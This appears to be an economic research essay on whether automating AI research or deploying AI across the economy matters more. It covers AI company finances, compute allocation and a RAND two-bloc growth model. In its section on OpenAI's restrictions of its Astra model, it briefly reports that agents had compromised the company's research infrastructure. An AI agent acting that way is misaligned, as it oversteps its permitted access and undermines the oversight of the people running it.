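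Capital deepening poses a harder problem for the estimate that research contributes one fifth of labor productivity growth, because research causes some of that deepening. Companies buy more equipment when better technology makes the purchase worthwhile. In a standard growth model with GATE's capital elasticity of 0.35, each point of TFP growth eventually produces about 1.5 points of labor productivity growth. Research's 0.4 points then become 0.6, or about a third of the total. If research caused all TFP growth, its share would be nearly two thirds.

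Under the rival assumption, a 1% increase in research still adds only half as much output as a 1% increase in labor, but research is the main source of past growth because research spending has grown much faster than the workforce. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion about where to use AI holds up better than their claim that research played a small part in past growth.

Economic output is also an incomplete measure of value. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to patients than it adds to GDP, and Amodei's hopes for AI are largely about advances like this. The objection is fair, but a cure needs clinical trials, factories and hospital staff as well as research. Erdil and Barnett don't deny that technology is essential, but they expect AI to speed up even science mainly by automating the work around research, such as building the facilities that experiments need.

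A further objection is that past data come from a world in which researchers were scarce. It takes more than two decades to educate a scientist, few people can do the most demanding work, and they can concentrate on it for only a few hours a day. AI could remove all these limits at once. It would remove similar limits in other occupations too, so the objection favors research less clearly than it seems to. But no past economy has had a thousand times more labor of either kind, so assuming that elasticities stay constant over such a range is a guess for both ordinary work and research.

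### Why AI research could be an exception

Even if research in general is hard to automate, AI research might be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even when the AI is expensive to run. Mistakes are less harmful in AI research than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for many failed experiments. The law doesn't require a license to do the work. AI companies also understand this job better than any other and own detailed records of it, including years of code and test results.

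Erdil and Barnett's main reply is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. They add that decades of better programming tools, and more recently AI assistants, had sped up research only marginally. That point was reasonable in early 2025 but is much weaker now, because agents do a large part of the programming at the leading laboratories and METR has found signs that progress there has sped up.

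Their argument also includes little about chip research, where returns look unusually high. In the historical data behind GATE's default settings, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research went with about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. For AI software, the default figure is 1.25. If AI automated chip design, it could strengthen the research loop without new algorithms. But factories would still have to make the better chips, so this version of the loop depends on suppliers and construction, as Epoch AI expects.

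Growth accounting also can't show which country would have the strategic advantage, because it gives a dollar of haircuts the same weight as a dollar of missile guidance. A country that puts its AI workers into AI research, chip design and cyber operations could be stronger in a conflict than one that puts them into shops and offices, even if the second country's economy grows faster.

### The predicted order in late 2026

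By late 2026, AI had changed work at the leading AI laboratories far more than it had changed most jobs. But in October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI use is growing quickly but that most companies use it lightly or not at all. They find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only a small and mixed effect on the labor market as a whole. They think AI is already speeding up research, and cite AI coding tools in AI research, the protein model AlphaFold, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.

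According to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, companies in information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while those in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it the least. AI has spread first through work that people do on computers, and AI research is an extreme case of such work.

Automation so far doesn't look much like the early waves that Erdil and Barnett described, which would reach retail workers and real estate agents before AI sped up research. Their reasoning about laboratory science has held up better. Mathematics and AI research need little physical work, so rapid progress in both is compatible with their view that biology will take longer. Their forecast is still technically open, because it concerns the full automation of research. It would be wrong if AI took over all AI research while people still did most ordinary jobs. Developments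 so far make that outcome more plausible than it was in 2025.

### Why small productivity gains don't settle the question

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, sees only "debatable and not large" signs of AI's value in national productivity. One might expect a visible effect if ordinary work were already the main source of that value. Furman estimated in November that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Extra spending on data centers had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that was for imported equipment.

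These figures measure the effect of building and financing AI. They leave out any gain from using it, so they don't estimate the value of broad automation. Furman gave a rough figure for that in July. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), he thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity since the end of 2019. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so AI would explain only a small part of the increase.

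The rest of the evidence is mixed. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, so growth has picked up since. Carollo and colleagues think this recent pickup comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after an adjustment for working hours, or for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment.

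Fortune (2026) reported in May that labor productivity had grown solidly while TFP had barely grown. In Erdil and Barnett's terms, that pattern suggests that each worker has more capital rather than better ways of working. It also resembles the mid-1990s, when labor productivity sped up more than TFP during the computer boom.

Others think the gains have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, describes the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase". This view draws on the J-curve, in which a new technology lowers companies' measured productivity while they learn to use it and benefits them later. Furman finds this plausible. He told Feng that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to use AI well and were gaining a lot from it, while most had not yet adopted it on a large scale. He expects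 annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

An increase of one percentage point would be far below what GATE's default settings imply, but still two and a half times the entire yearly contribution that Erdil and Barnett attribute to research. It would support their claim about value if it came mostly from AI in offices, shops and factories, even though AI had transformed AI research first, but would count against that claim if it came mostly from new drugs, materials and designs that AI had discovered.

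The order in which AI changes different kinds of work doesn't show whether automating AI research or automating the wider economy matters more. A company may automate its own research first because the work is familiar and close at hand, and later earn far more from customers in other industries. The small productivity gains from AI so far aren't evidence for research either, since discoveries also take years to show up in national productivity figures.

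A better test of the case for broad automation may come when AI labor is no longer scarce. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the data centers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. AI research alone is unlikely to employ that many, so the value of the new capacity will depend heavily on whether companies outside AI research find work for the agents and are willing to pay for it.

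## How deployment pays for compute and how companies divide it

The data centers under construction cost much more than AI companies have earned so far. Developers pay for them through the deployment loop, using current or expected income from customers to rent more chips. They use some of those chips to serve customers, which brings in more income, and the rest for research, which gives them better models to sell.

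### When revenue relieves a shortage of compute

A shortage of compute for experiments can limit the speed of automated research only while the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model of the research loop so that better AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the company level, and expect loops through the wider economy to be slower.

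In the basic model, s and u measure how the pace of algorithmic progress responds to better algorithms and to more capable AI, and v measures how capability responds to better algorithms. The extension needs five more elasticities:

- y is the change in revenue when capability rises by 1%.
- t is the change in capability when training compute rises by 1%.
- d is the change in capability when data rises by 1%.
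- e is the change in the pace of algorithmic progress when compute for experiments rises by 1%.
- k is the same change when the compute that runs automated researchers rises by 1%.

Progress then accelerates by itself if:

u × v / (1 − s) + y × (t + d) + v × y × (e + k) / (1 − s) > 1

Each part of the sum is a different route from better AI to still better AI:

- u × v / (1 − s) is the research loop without any extra money.
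- y × (t + d) is the route in which revenue buys training compute and data, which make the next model more capable.
- v × y × (e + k) / (1 − s) is the route in which revenue buys research compute, which improves the algorithms.

The formula assumes that s is below 1 and that 1% more revenue adds 1% more new compute and data.

With the made-up values used earlier (s = 0.5, u = 0.2 and v = 2), the research loop alone contributes 0.8, which is too little to keep it from slowing down. If t = 2, d = 0, e + k = 0.3, and revenue rises by only 0.1% for each 1% gain in capability, the two routes through revenue add 0.2 and 0.12. The total is then 1.12, so the loop accelerates instead of slowing down.

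Revenue has to grow more if experiments are the bottleneck. Extra thinking then achieves nothing, so u and k fall to 0, while e might rise to 0.5. The condition becomes 4 × y > 1, so revenue has to rise by more than 0.25% for each 1% gain in capability. With these values, revenue must grow at least 3.2-fold whenever effective compute grows tenfold.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Revenue has been growing at about that rate or faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion. OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to just over $40 billion, and Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months. These two figures are not fully comparable because,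 when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Combined revenue therefore grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so the made-up threshold of 3.2 falls between these two growth rates. But revenue also grows when more people use existing models, which You and Bye distinguish from growth due to better models. If the two causes contributed equally in 2025, better models alone would have raised revenue only 2.2-fold, well below the threshold.

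Growth may also be slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The table uses figures from the company's share prospectus, as given in Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. The second-quarter compute figure is calculated from the ratio below it.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
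|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | About $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute spending, on chips rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. Compute spending includes research that may bring in revenue only through later models, so the falling ratio of revenue to compute spending doesn't show that the loop is weakening.

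Anthropic's business covers its running costs, generating $6.6 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI depends more on investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 and more than its annualized revenue in August. Anthropic is catching up in compute spending, which is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

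### How expected sales pay for chips

Developers can spend money before they earn it. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centers and chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to this plan. Investors committed much of that money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

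Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for AI chips designed by Google. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected, is repaid last and carries 8.5% interest. Lenders were thus willing to rely directly on Anthropic's future sales for some of the money, but they wanted an established supplier to share the risk on most of it. Google gave similar support for $15.2 billion of loans to build the data centers.

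The same contracts could lead Anthropic to cut research if its deployment revenue fell. By November, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute, and research would be one of the few large costs it could cut quickly.

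Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The supply of chips and data centers is a harder limit, because companies can outbid each other for existing chips much faster than the industry can make new ones. The leading developers probably don't own most AI compute, so they can grow for a while by outbidding other users. After that, they could keep growing as fast only if the whole industry built faster. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, since spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

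### Whether customers' use improves the models

Deployment produces experience as well as revenue, but there is much less evidence for the value of experience. Cunningham and colleagues support the data part of their loop with a theoretical paper, and they list how much capability responds to data among the elasticities that researchers still have to estimate.

The history of the market suggests that having more users, or having them earlier, doesn't give a company a lasting lead. ChatGPT had a long head start and has more than a billion weekly users, by Sacra's count. If ordinary conversations improved models strongly, OpenAI should have been hard to catch, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue, mainly by selling to businesses. Anthropic released its coding agent two months before OpenAI released one, but customers still move their work back and forth between the two companies as new models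 come out.

These comparisons don't rule out a smaller effect, or a large one from the right kind of data. A record of an agent's failed attempt to repair a program, followed by the customer's correction, could teach a model much more than a million casual chats. Some deployers are trying to use such data themselves. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Having its own model gives Cursor more control over cost and behavior, but doesn't show how much its users' data helped.

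Developers also can't learn from everything their customers do with their models. Some companies that host open models advertise that they keep no customer data, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the handling of retained data among the problems that hurt sales of one of Anthropic's models. Businesses whose work would teach developers the most may be especially unwilling to share it.

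Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. MiniMax wanted Claude's answers and could collect them without having many customers of its own, so if anything, the case shows that wide deployment gives competitors something to copy. A developer could measure how much its customer data helps by training two otherwise identical models, one with records of customer use and one without. Until someone publishes such a test, money is the better-supported reason to think that deployment strengthens research.

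### What research compute is for

Most research compute doesn't go into the models that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
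| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Companies that follow the leader evidently still have to do most of their own exploring, though three companies are too few to be sure. Followers might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leader which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider that figure too low. Epoch AI adds that large laboratories also learn from small ones.

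Final training runs use a small share of compute, so a developer can cut experiments and move those chips to customers for months without delaying its next model. It will then have fewer tested ideas for the model after that.

There are few public figures on how AI companies split compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, based on press reports of the company's projections, which gives research about 60% of the total.

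### The value of one more chip-hour

A developer should use a chip for research when the expected gain in future advantage is worth more than the margin from selling the chip's time. The margin is what the customer pays minus the extra costs of serving that customer. The chip's rent doesn't affect this choice, because the developer owes it either way. The choice depends on the value of the next hour of chip time, not the average hour. Even if research is the most valuable thing a company does, the next hour could be worth more if sold to a customer, because the company has already run its best experiments.

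Suppose a developer rents a billion chip-hours a quarter at $2 each and earns a margin of $4 on each hour it sells. Suppose also that the last hour of research adds future profit worth $1,200 million divided by the total number of research hours. The developer should do more research if it uses only 100 million hours, because the last hour is worth $12, and less if it uses 600 million, because the last hour is worth $2. The best split is 300 million hours for research, where the last hour is worth the same $4 as an hour sold, and 700 million for sale. The table shows how this split changes with circumstances.

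| Circumstances | Value of selling an hour | Value of research, compared with the starting case | Research hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4 | Same | 300 million |
| Investors hold back, so $1 now is worth $1.50 later | $6 | Same | 200 million |
| Rivals start a price war | $3 | Same | 400 million |
| Rivals copy each discovery within months | $4 | Half | 150 million |
| A compute shortage raises prices | $6 | Same | 200 million |
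| The shortage also makes efficient algorithms more valuable | $6 | 1.5 times | 300 million |

Investors can push a developer toward research or toward sales. Patient investors let it give up sales today for a better model in two years. However, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. A developer that needs to please investors wary of heavy spending has a reason to sell more of its chip time.

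Competition can shift compute toward research or away from it. Price cuts favor research because they make serving customers less profitable. New model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Copying makes research less valuable to the company that pays for it, but a close race can make research more valuable if customers switch to whichever model is slightly better. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to close the research loop, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

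A chip shortage raises the value of every use of a chip, so its effect on how companies divide their compute is hard to predict. There is good evidence of a shortage in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals are also evidence, since the company would hardly have paid those prices unless it expected an extra chip-hour to be worth at least that much. Better hardware provides some relief. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

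A developer that expects the research loop to compound might value research ten times as highly as in the starting case. Even the last of its billion hours of compute would then be worth $12 in research, more than it would earn if sold, so the developer would sell nothing. It would still owe $2 billion in rent every quarter, and without investors to cover this, it would have to sell 500 million hours to keep its chips.

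Such a developer might even choose to sell more compute than it has to. An hour sold today at a margin of $4 pays the rent on two hours next quarter. Selling therefore makes sense unless research loses more than half its value by waiting three months, which might happen in a fast research loop. In a severe shortage, the developer might also be unable to use the money to replace the compute it sold, because there may not be two more hours to rent.

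### What OpenAI did when it had to restrict its strongest models

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. It then required work on Astra to take place in research environments with higher security, which made that research harder. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

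These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in OpenAI's data. For every 100 chips in use before the change, Astra-class models went from using about 25 to 10 and other models from 75 to 88, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the compute they could no longer put toward Astra.

In terms of the worked example, OpenAI had many research projects that nearly qualified for chips before the restrictions. The value of the company's research probably doesn't drop sharply after the best project. This fits with the low share of compute that goes to final training runs, since a laboratory with many experiments waiting can quickly put idle chips to use.

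The case is weaker evidence than a true experiment, because OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Teams were still adapting to the new restrictions, so some of the growth in other work might have happened anyway. The data cover only reinforcement learning over one week, so they can't show whether any of the missing 2% went to customers, or whether chips would have moved to customers if the restrictions had lasted for months. The replacement work may also have been less valuable, since a thousand chips might advance the frontier much less when training an older model than when training Astra.

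### A proposal to move compute from research to customers

Governments might one day want to change this division. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a way to do this without simply leaving chips idle.

Experts would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a risk threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as running models for customers, developing new applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society better able to withstand its misuse. IFP wants any policy to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI and to avoid putting cautious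 companies at a disadvantage. It expects AI could still improve much faster than today under such a plan, and warns against slowing progress without careful thought.

An incentive could achieve this. In the worked example, a charge of $2 on each hour of research would lead the developer to cut its research from 300 million hours to 200 million and sell the other 100 million to customers. This shift costs the developer less than a ban would, because the research hours it gives up are the least valuable ones.

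When OpenAI restricted one class of models in August, nearly all the freed chips went to other research rather than serving customers or sitting idle. A charge on a list of dangerous activities could likewise lead laboratories to move their compute to whatever the list left out. Some of that work could be harmless, but some could improve the algorithms for the next dangerous model. To move compute to customers, the rules would have to cover most research that makes AI more capable, so they would be much broader than the targeted policy IFP has in mind.

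## A model that contains both loops

Moving chips from research to customers, as the Institute for Progress proposes, would slow the research loop and strengthen the deployment loop. Whether a country would lose its lead by doing this depends on how strong each loop is. Sytsma's RAND report models both loops in one set of equations for two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a single country or an alliance. The equations show when the income gap between the blocs closes and when it keeps growing.

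### The gaps between leader and follower

Each gap in the model is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means it has four times as much. Doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one, and doubling it again makes the lead sixteenfold.

Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps:

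Δẋ = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Δż = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The dots mark yearly changes, and the symbols mean the following:

- Δx is the technology gap, or how much more the leader gets out of each unit of labor, human or AI.
- Δz is the deployment gap, or how much more AI labor the leader puts to work across its economy.
- Δh is the gap in hardware that runs this AI labor.
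- Δy is the gap in income per person.
- λx, λz and λh describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means that the gap closes. At −0.14, it halves in about five years.
- β measures how much wider use of AI improves technology.
- ρ measures how much better technology widens the use of AI.
- μ measures how much higher income adds to the hardware lead.
- τ measures how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment.
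- φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. It lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

Hardware is scarce when the deployment gap would otherwise be larger than the hardware gap. The leader then has too few chips to run all the AI labor it wants, and it learns only from the labor it can run. If other capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δz when hardware is ample and Δx + Δh when it is scarce. If capital adjusts slowly, a technology lead takes longer to raise income.

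The research loop appears only in λx, which also covers everything that helps the follower catch up, such as copying and hiring. So λx is positive only if the loop is stronger than these effects, and a negative λx can describe a world in which the loop works but its discoveries spread too fast for a lead to build.

The deployment loop runs through β, ρ and μ. Sytsma leaves out any direct link from hardware to technology, so the leader in the model can't use its extra chips for experiments, although real developers spend much of their money on computing power for experiments.

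### Three ways for a lead to grow

After the head start has faded, a lead can keep growing in three ways.

| Route | Condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | λx > 0 | With ample or scarce hardware |
| Deployment flywheel | β × ρ > λx × λz | With ample hardware |
| Hardware reinvestment | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) | With scarce hardware |

If λx is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its research by more than the follower gains from copying, so a technology lead is self-reinforcing. The lead then grows for all the values that Sytsma allows for the other symbols.

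In the deployment flywheel, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology. The strength of this loop is β × ρ, and the strength of the forces that close the two gaps, such as imitation and the saturation of the leader's market, is λx × λz. So the flywheel can produce a growing lead even if the leader's discoveries leak to the follower.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't widen its use of AI until it has bought more chips. Its technology raises its income, the income pays for hardware, and the hardware allows wider use. A larger μ helps the leader by raising the left side of the condition and lowering the right side.

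### The "stable gap" case

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of made-up values. One of them, the "stable gap", sets λx, λz and λh to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. By itself, each gap would halve in a little under five years.

A technology gap of 1 means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. With ample hardware, a gap of that size widens the deployment gap by 0.4 a year, while 15% of the deployment gap fades each year. The two effects balance when the deployment gap is 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.67. A deployment gap of 2.67 adds 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53, to the technology gap each year. The technology gap loses only 0.15 a year to fading, so the lead grows.

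When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap. It settles at 0.5, where the income gap of 1.5 adds 0.075 a year and the same amount fades. A hardware gap of that size adds only 0.1 a year to the technology gap, less than the 0.15 that leaks away, so the lead shrinks.

The conditions in the previous table give the same answers:

| | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
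| Strength of the loop | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| Strength of the forces that close the gap | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 |
| What happens to the lead | It grows, and the gaps eventually double about every 5 years | It shrinks, and the gaps eventually halve about every 32 years |

The name "stable gap" fits only the version with scarce hardware. The lead is temporary even in that version, but it would shrink so slowly that a government would hardly notice. A fourfold lead would take about 32 years to fall to twofold.

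The hardware shortage protects the follower in this case, but only narrowly. If μ rises from 0.05 to 0.065, the strength of the loop becomes 0.0130 and the forces against it fall to 0.0128, so the lead grows. A hardware shortage can therefore hold a leader back or entrench it, depending on how much of its extra income it turns into hardware.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random ones. In about 20% of the runs, the lead eventually disappeared. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead was on course to grow, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These runs count as a decisive economic advantage under the formal definition, though a follower that close behind would still have plenty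 of ways to respond.

A 100-fold income gap is extreme. The leader's income would have to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's for 20 years to open one. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's annual output.

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely. When capital adjusted quickly, the share of runs that reached that gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year head start. The share in which the lead disappeared stayed near 20%, which follows almost directly from the form of the equations, because the size of a gap doesn't affect the values that determine whether it grows.

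Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment was responsible for 80 (4%), and the deployment flywheel alone for two. The research loop was also faster, with a median time of about 10 years when λx was positive and about 14.5 years when it was not, according to a companion essay by Sytsma. The fastest runs took three years.

### How much of the result was an assumption

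The figure of 96% is weaker evidence than it seems that the research loop matters far more than the deployment loop, because it depends partly on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the 4,000 runs. In those roughly 2,500 runs, the research loop was stronger than the leaks from the start, so the lead had to grow.

A fairer comparison is how often each group of runs reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma doesn't give these rates, but the following estimates can be calculated from the report's tables and the range for λx.

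| Outcome after 20 years | λx positive (about 2,500 runs) | λx negative (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is on course to disappear | 0% | 56% |
| The lead grows but is below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| The lead has reached 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

In the model, a positive λx makes a 100-fold gap about 14 times as likely, but this doesn't show how likely a positive λx is. If only 10% of the runs had one, the research loop would account for about 61% of the 100-fold gaps instead of 96%. The share of all runs reaching such a gap would fall from 51% to about 13%.

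The evidence from AI companies gives little reason to start with a probability of 62.5%. In 2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind the frontier, so knowledge was leaking from the leaders roughly as fast as their research produced it. This could change if developers keep their best models to themselves.

The upper end of the range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma bases it on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software progress, and assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting lead. This gives a gain of 0.53 a year, which Sytsma treats as a λx of 0.5. But the gain is added to the gap each year, while λx multiplies the gap, so the two are equivalent only when the gap is 1. A λx of 0.5 understates the research loop when the gap is smaller than that and increasingly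 overstates it as the gap grows larger. A steady gain of 0.53 a year would also produce a 100-fold technology lead after about nine years, but only if the follower failed to automate its own research during that time.

The deployment flywheel is rare because hardware stops it. In the companion essay, Sytsma attributes the rarity to the very narrow conditions that the flywheel requires, but the required inequality, β × ρ > λx × λz, holds about 86% of the time with values drawn from the report's ranges and a negative λx. At the middle of the ranges, ρ is 0.5 and μ is about 0.05, so a technology lead widens deployment about ten times as strongly as an income lead of the same size widens hardware. The leader soon wants to run more AI than its chips allow, and its growth then depends on reinvestment.

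### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and hardware expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

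| Policy | Strength | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if it was negative. A follower therefore has a much better chance against a lead that comes from deployment and reinvestment. But there were only about 80 such runs, so each percentage point is less than one run.

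Part of the difference comes from how Sytsma designed the policies. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while positive values run up to 0.5, so the policy can turn only 12% of them negative. The results show that a modest slowdown of the leader's research can't stop a strong research loop, but Sytsma didn't test a larger slowdown. He also didn't test theft of the leader's models, which would shrink the technology gap at once.

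Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this most strongly for the research loop, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, and far fewer if it waited. Against a deployment-driven lead, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and strengthening the policy from weak to strong tripled its success rate.

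It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The follower would need to control chips or supply chains that the leader depends on, and a country with that much control over hardware might not be behind for long.

### Growth without limits

The model is linear, so a gap twice as large changes twice as fast, however large it is. This is a reasonable approximation for small gaps but absurd for very large ones. With a λx of 0.5 and no other effects, a 10% technology lead would grow to a ratio with more than 900 digits within 20 years.

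In reality, a larger gap gives the follower more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size. Software also has limits. A fast research loop could reach them within a few years, and the follower would then catch up. Keeping λx positive for 20 years assumes that this doesn't happen in that time, so the model is more informative about a lead's early growth than about its eventual size.

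The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. It can do every job, and each AI worker is between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person. A bloc can therefore keep growing by adding chips and machines, without running short of people. The model describes a time after AI has automated all work, so it can't show which loop would get a country to that point sooner.

Sytsma also derives the equations for the case where AI and people replace each other less easily, and finds that a lead can still keep growing. But the derivation covers only an elasticity of substitution above 1, and the report includes no simulations of this version. Below 1, the supply of people would limit how much useful labor a bloc could get from AI, however much it deployed. Two blocs with plenty of AI would then have nearly the same effective labor, and the leader's deployment advantage would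 disappear. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, uses an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks, so the case below 1 deserves more attention.

### What is known about β, ρ and μ

Sytsma found no data on β or ρ and let both vary between 0 and 1. Even with a β of 0.5, the middle of that range, a bloc that used ten times as much AI as its rival would multiply its technology lead by about three every year, before accounting for leaks. ChatGPT's long lead in users gave OpenAI nothing like that advantage over Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt the upper half of the range, at least for what companies learn from ordinary conversations.

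Experiments by companies show that learning from users works, but the measured gains are smaller or hard to translate into productivity. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomized tests, seven of eight new versions increased user engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The models also became better at following instructions. But engagement isn't economic output, and the main training signal came from paid annotators who compared responses. Signals from users, such as emoji reactions, were noisy even after heavy filtering.

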